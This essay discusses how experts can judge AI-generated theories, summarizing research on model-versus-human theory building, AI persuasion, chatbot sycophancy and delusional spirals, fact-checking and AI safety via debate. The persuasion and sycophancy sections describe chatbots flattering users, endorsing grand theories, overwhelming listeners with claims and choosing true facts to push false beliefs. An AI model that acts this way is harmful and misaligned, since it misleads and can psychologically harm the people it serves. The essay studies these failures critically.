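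### Rating a whole theory

Experts often have neither, so they judge whether the theory as a whole seems good. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues compared these judgements with how well the theories predicted. They asked 25 models, 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students to explain why some academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality and others don't.

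The contributors chose from 13 features of a paper, such as its field and the estimated share of women among its authors. For each kind of inequality, they picked the five features they expected to matter most and the three pairs they expected to matter most in combination. They also predicted the direction of each effect and wrote a theory to explain their choices.

The researchers compared these predictions with the strongest patterns that a machine-learning analysis had found in about 80,000 papers for race and 95,000 for gender. For single features, a choice among the strongest five earned one point if its predicted direction was right and lost one point if it was wrong. Any other choice counted as zero. An individual's score was the total divided by five, so a perfect score was 1, and guessing averaged 0. The researchers also averaged each group's predictions and scored the result.

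| | Average model | Average person | Models pooled | People pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.475 | 0.584 |
| Gender, single features | 0.624 | 0.578 | 0.693 | 0.731 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.400 | 0.128 | 0.528 | 0.348 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.013 | −0.005 | −0.017 | −0.009 |

Individual models did significantly better than individual people on single features for gender and on pairs for race, and about equally well on the other two tasks. Pooling helped people more on single features, and put them significantly ahead of the models for race. The other pooled differences could be due to chance. On pairs for gender, where almost everyone did no better than guessing, the 17 people who had published on the subject averaged 0.118. Their knowledge may have helped, but with so many comparisons, this one result could also be due to chance.

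People gained more from pooling because they made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. Their predictions were 86% more diverse than the models' on average, and the gap was even larger for written explanations. A program that groups texts by similarity of meaning put 92% to 100% of the models' explanations in a single cluster for each task, compared with 10% to 32% of people's. A shared writing style may explain some of this, but it can't explain why the models' predictions were also more alike.

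Two professors and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then rated the theories without knowing who had written them, and all three preferred the models' theories. Before seeing the results, the models typically wrote about 270 to 300 words and drew diagrams with seven causal links and five unobserved factors. People typically wrote 120 to 130 words, with five links and two unobserved factors. GPT-5.5 gave higher ratings to theories with more links, but those theories did not predict significantly better.

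If anything, extra links should make us more cautious. Suppose each link in a theory has an independent 90% chance of being right. A theory with five links then has a 59% chance of being entirely right, and one with seven has a 48% chance. The story about taxes and elites makes the debt rule more satisfying, but the rule and story together have more ways to be wrong than the rule alone.

The raters scored the theories on clarity, causal reasoning, depth, creativity and persuasiveness. They did not try to judge whether a theory was likely to be true, so readers could mistake a good rating for evidence of truth.

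After seeing the real patterns, contributors could revise their theories. The models changed theirs 42% more than people did, measured by the change in meaning, and made them more complex. People revised more when their predictions had been more wrong, but the size of a model's revision had no clear relation to how wrong its predictions had been. So when a model rewrites its theory, that is weak evidence that it has learned from a failed prediction.

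People and models also shared some mistakes. One of the strongest pairs for gender was publication in a social science journal and the share of women among the authors. Everyone who chose this pair for gender predicted the wrong direction, as did 82% of those who chose it for race, so a panel of experts and models would have agreed on the wrong answer.

The experiment has important limits. The patterns are correlations, so a sound causal theory could contradict them. The experiment covers only one topic, and defines it loosely: a paper could count as discussing racial inequality just because its abstract contained the word "race". Only two people rated theories, one rating 160 of the 784 and the other 80, so the finding about complexity and ratings depends on GPT-5.5. Some of the papers might have been in the models' training data. People also spent an average of only 2.7 hours on the task.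 A historian who had studied public debt for decades might judge the debt rule much better than these contributors judged theories about academic papers.

### How persuasion affects judgement

A model can also argue for its theory, and models are now very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Relative to a chat about something else, AI moved ratings by about 14 points, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them by about 8.

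The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also couldn't tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

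These listeners were mostly not experts, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. Its advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, so a specialist might resist better. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A historian could therefore wait before reaching a verdict, though the effect of good arguments presumably fades too. Limiting the length of the model's case would be more useful, because the historian could then check every claim in it.

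Persuasion can also reinforce what someone already believes. Chatbots tend toward sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user. One person discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church.

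A model did most of the labelling, and its labels agreed moderately with human labels. The researchers also looked for people who had come to harm, so these percentages don't describe typical users. They do show that a chatbot can keep endorsing a grand theory through a very long conversation. If someone develops a law of history in such a conversation, the chatbot's endorsement is not evidence for it.

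Checking the facts doesn't remove this problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability while talking to a chatbot. In this model, a chatbot that states only true facts can still lead the user to a false belief by choosing facts that support that belief.

Suppose 30% of heavily indebted states have a civil war within 30 years, the same rate as for large states in general, so debt is irrelevant. A user thinks there is a 5% chance that the rate for indebted states is really 90%, and the chatbot describes five indebted states that had civil wars. If the user treats these as a random sample, each one triples the odds that the debt rule is true. Together they multiply the odds by 243, which raises the user's belief from 5% to 93%. But about six of any 20 heavily indebted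 states should have had civil wars, so the chatbot could easily find five, and an auditor who checked all five would find no errors.

### Illusions of understanding

A reader who follows an explanation easily may also think they understand more than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, after trying to explain step by step how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

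The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI tools could spread this illusion among scientists. They also warned of two others. One is an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which researchers think they are considering every plausible hypothesis but consider only those their tools can test. The other is an illusion of objectivity, in which researchers think a tool has no point of view or represents every point of view.

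All three could affect someone judging the debt rule. That person might follow the story about taxes and elites but be unable to say what it implies for a particular state. They might overlook causes that are harder to count than debt, such as an army's humiliation. And they might treat the model as neutral, although it learned from historians who had their own views.

Messeri and Crockett did not test their argument with an experiment, and people can acquire the same illusions from a good lecturer. But Li and colleagues' results support the worry about breadth. Someone who asked all 25 models for a theory might think they had consulted widely, when they had mostly heard variations on one idea.

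We can test for the illusion of explanatory depth by asking several historians who accept the theory to each write down, without the model's help, what it implies for a state they haven't yet studied. If their answers conflict, at least some of them have misunderstood the theory, or it is too vague to imply anything.

### Using models to check models

Experts can't check everything, but other models can already help check some facts. Huang and colleagues' own checking program, which searches for relevant papers and then queries each one in detail, was 27.5 percentage points more accurate on their test than SAFE, an earlier fact-checker. Automated checkers still do badly on harder material. *Peerify* (2026) tests whether they can verify claims made in peer reviews, which are often about the quality of an argument. On 300 claims that people had sorted into four categories, no checker had an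 accuracy above 0.38.

Using several models helps less if they share a bias, as AI analysts trained on much the same text might. Suppose three critics each have a 20% chance of missing an error in the debt rule. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. But if, once one critic has missed it, each of the others has a 90% chance of missing it too, all three will miss it about 16% of the time, and the second and third critics add little.

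In the experiment on theories of inequality, Li and colleagues measured how much contributors' errors differed, with 0 meaning that everyone made identical errors. For single features and race, the figure was 0.21 for the models and 0.43 for people, and people's errors were more varied on all four tasks. GPT-5.5's ratings also correlated at 0.82 with the professors', so a model added to a panel of human reviewers may share their taste for elaborate theories. A critic with different information, such as a model that can search an archive unavailable to the first, would probably help more than another similar model.

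In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei made the more ambitious proposal that two models argue opposite sides while a person judges. They hoped that defending a falsehood would be harder than exposing one, so that judges could reach the truth on questions they couldn't answer alone. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who couldn't read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

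However, each question had a correct answer in the story, and the judges could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. No single text contains the answer to whether debt leads to civil war. Both debaters might also share a false assumption, as almost everyone did about women authors and social science journals, so neither would challenge it. People also respond to the number of claims, so the debater who makes more of them might win, though equal word limits would reduce this problem. Debate is probably most useful for finding objections that an expert can then investigate, since the specialists in *DeepFact* did well once they had a specific dispute to settle.

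Another remedy is to break a theory into parts and check each one. For the debt rule, the parts would include each state's debts, each war, the rate of war among lightly indebted states, and the claim that taxes divided the elite. This shows which parts have evidence and stops a reader from accepting the whole theory because most of it is true. *DeepFact* similarly treats a whole sentence as faulty if one part is faulty.

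But the list must include the connections between the parts, since a spurious pattern can link facts that are each correct. If a model draws up the list, it may leave out the assumption that most needs checking, so an expert should at least review the list before anyone starts checking the items on it.

### Giving experts something to test

Experts can check a claim much more easily when it comes with a specific place to look for evidence. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) describes asking that model to identify the artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808, held at Yale. He had already spent many hours on the question without success. In 22 minutes the model named an artist called Chabot and predicted that a little-known source in a paper archive would prove the attribution. It did, so Humphries didn't have to decide whether the model's reasoning was convincing.

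After he published the result, he heard from a museum curator who, with a colleague, had identified the same artist two years earlier. They had used the finding in an exhibition but never put it online, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answer from them. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the identification is correct.

Humphries also had the model correct an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook by checking the handwritten quantities and prices against the book's own sub-totals and account totals. A misread number usually makes the totals disagree, so a historian could verify any correction with a calculator.

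In *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), Humphries argues that historians can't keep pace with agents that do years of work in minutes. This makes it hard to audit every theory, since a model could produce hundreds of laws of history in the two and a half weeks a historian might need to check the sources of one. Instead of reading every theory in full, historians could require each to come with a prediction about the contents of a specific document nobody has examined. They could then check the documents that would count most heavily against the theories if the predictions were wrong.

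A single source could settle which artist made the sketchbook. Testing a law about large states requires many sources, but checking each one can still be manageable. If the debt rule is true, states that stayed at peace for 30 years should rarely have been heavily indebted at the start. A historian could choose long-peaceful states whose accounts nobody has studied and compare their debt service with their revenue.

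Suppose a quarter of large states are heavily indebted, and 30% of large states have a civil war within 30 years. If the rule is true, 90% of the heavily indebted states and 10% of the others have a civil war in that time. Fewer than 4% of the peaceful states would then have heavy debts, compared with 25% if debt is irrelevant. Finding heavy debts in a peaceful state therefore has a likelihood ratio of about one seventh, and finding light debts about 1.29.

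Ten independent peaceful states with light debts would raise the probability that the rule is true from 5% to 39%. If one of the ten turned out to have heavy debts, the probability would rise only to about 7%. A historian would still have to decide whether a king's advances from his tax collectors counted as debt, but could do so without an opinion on why states collapse.
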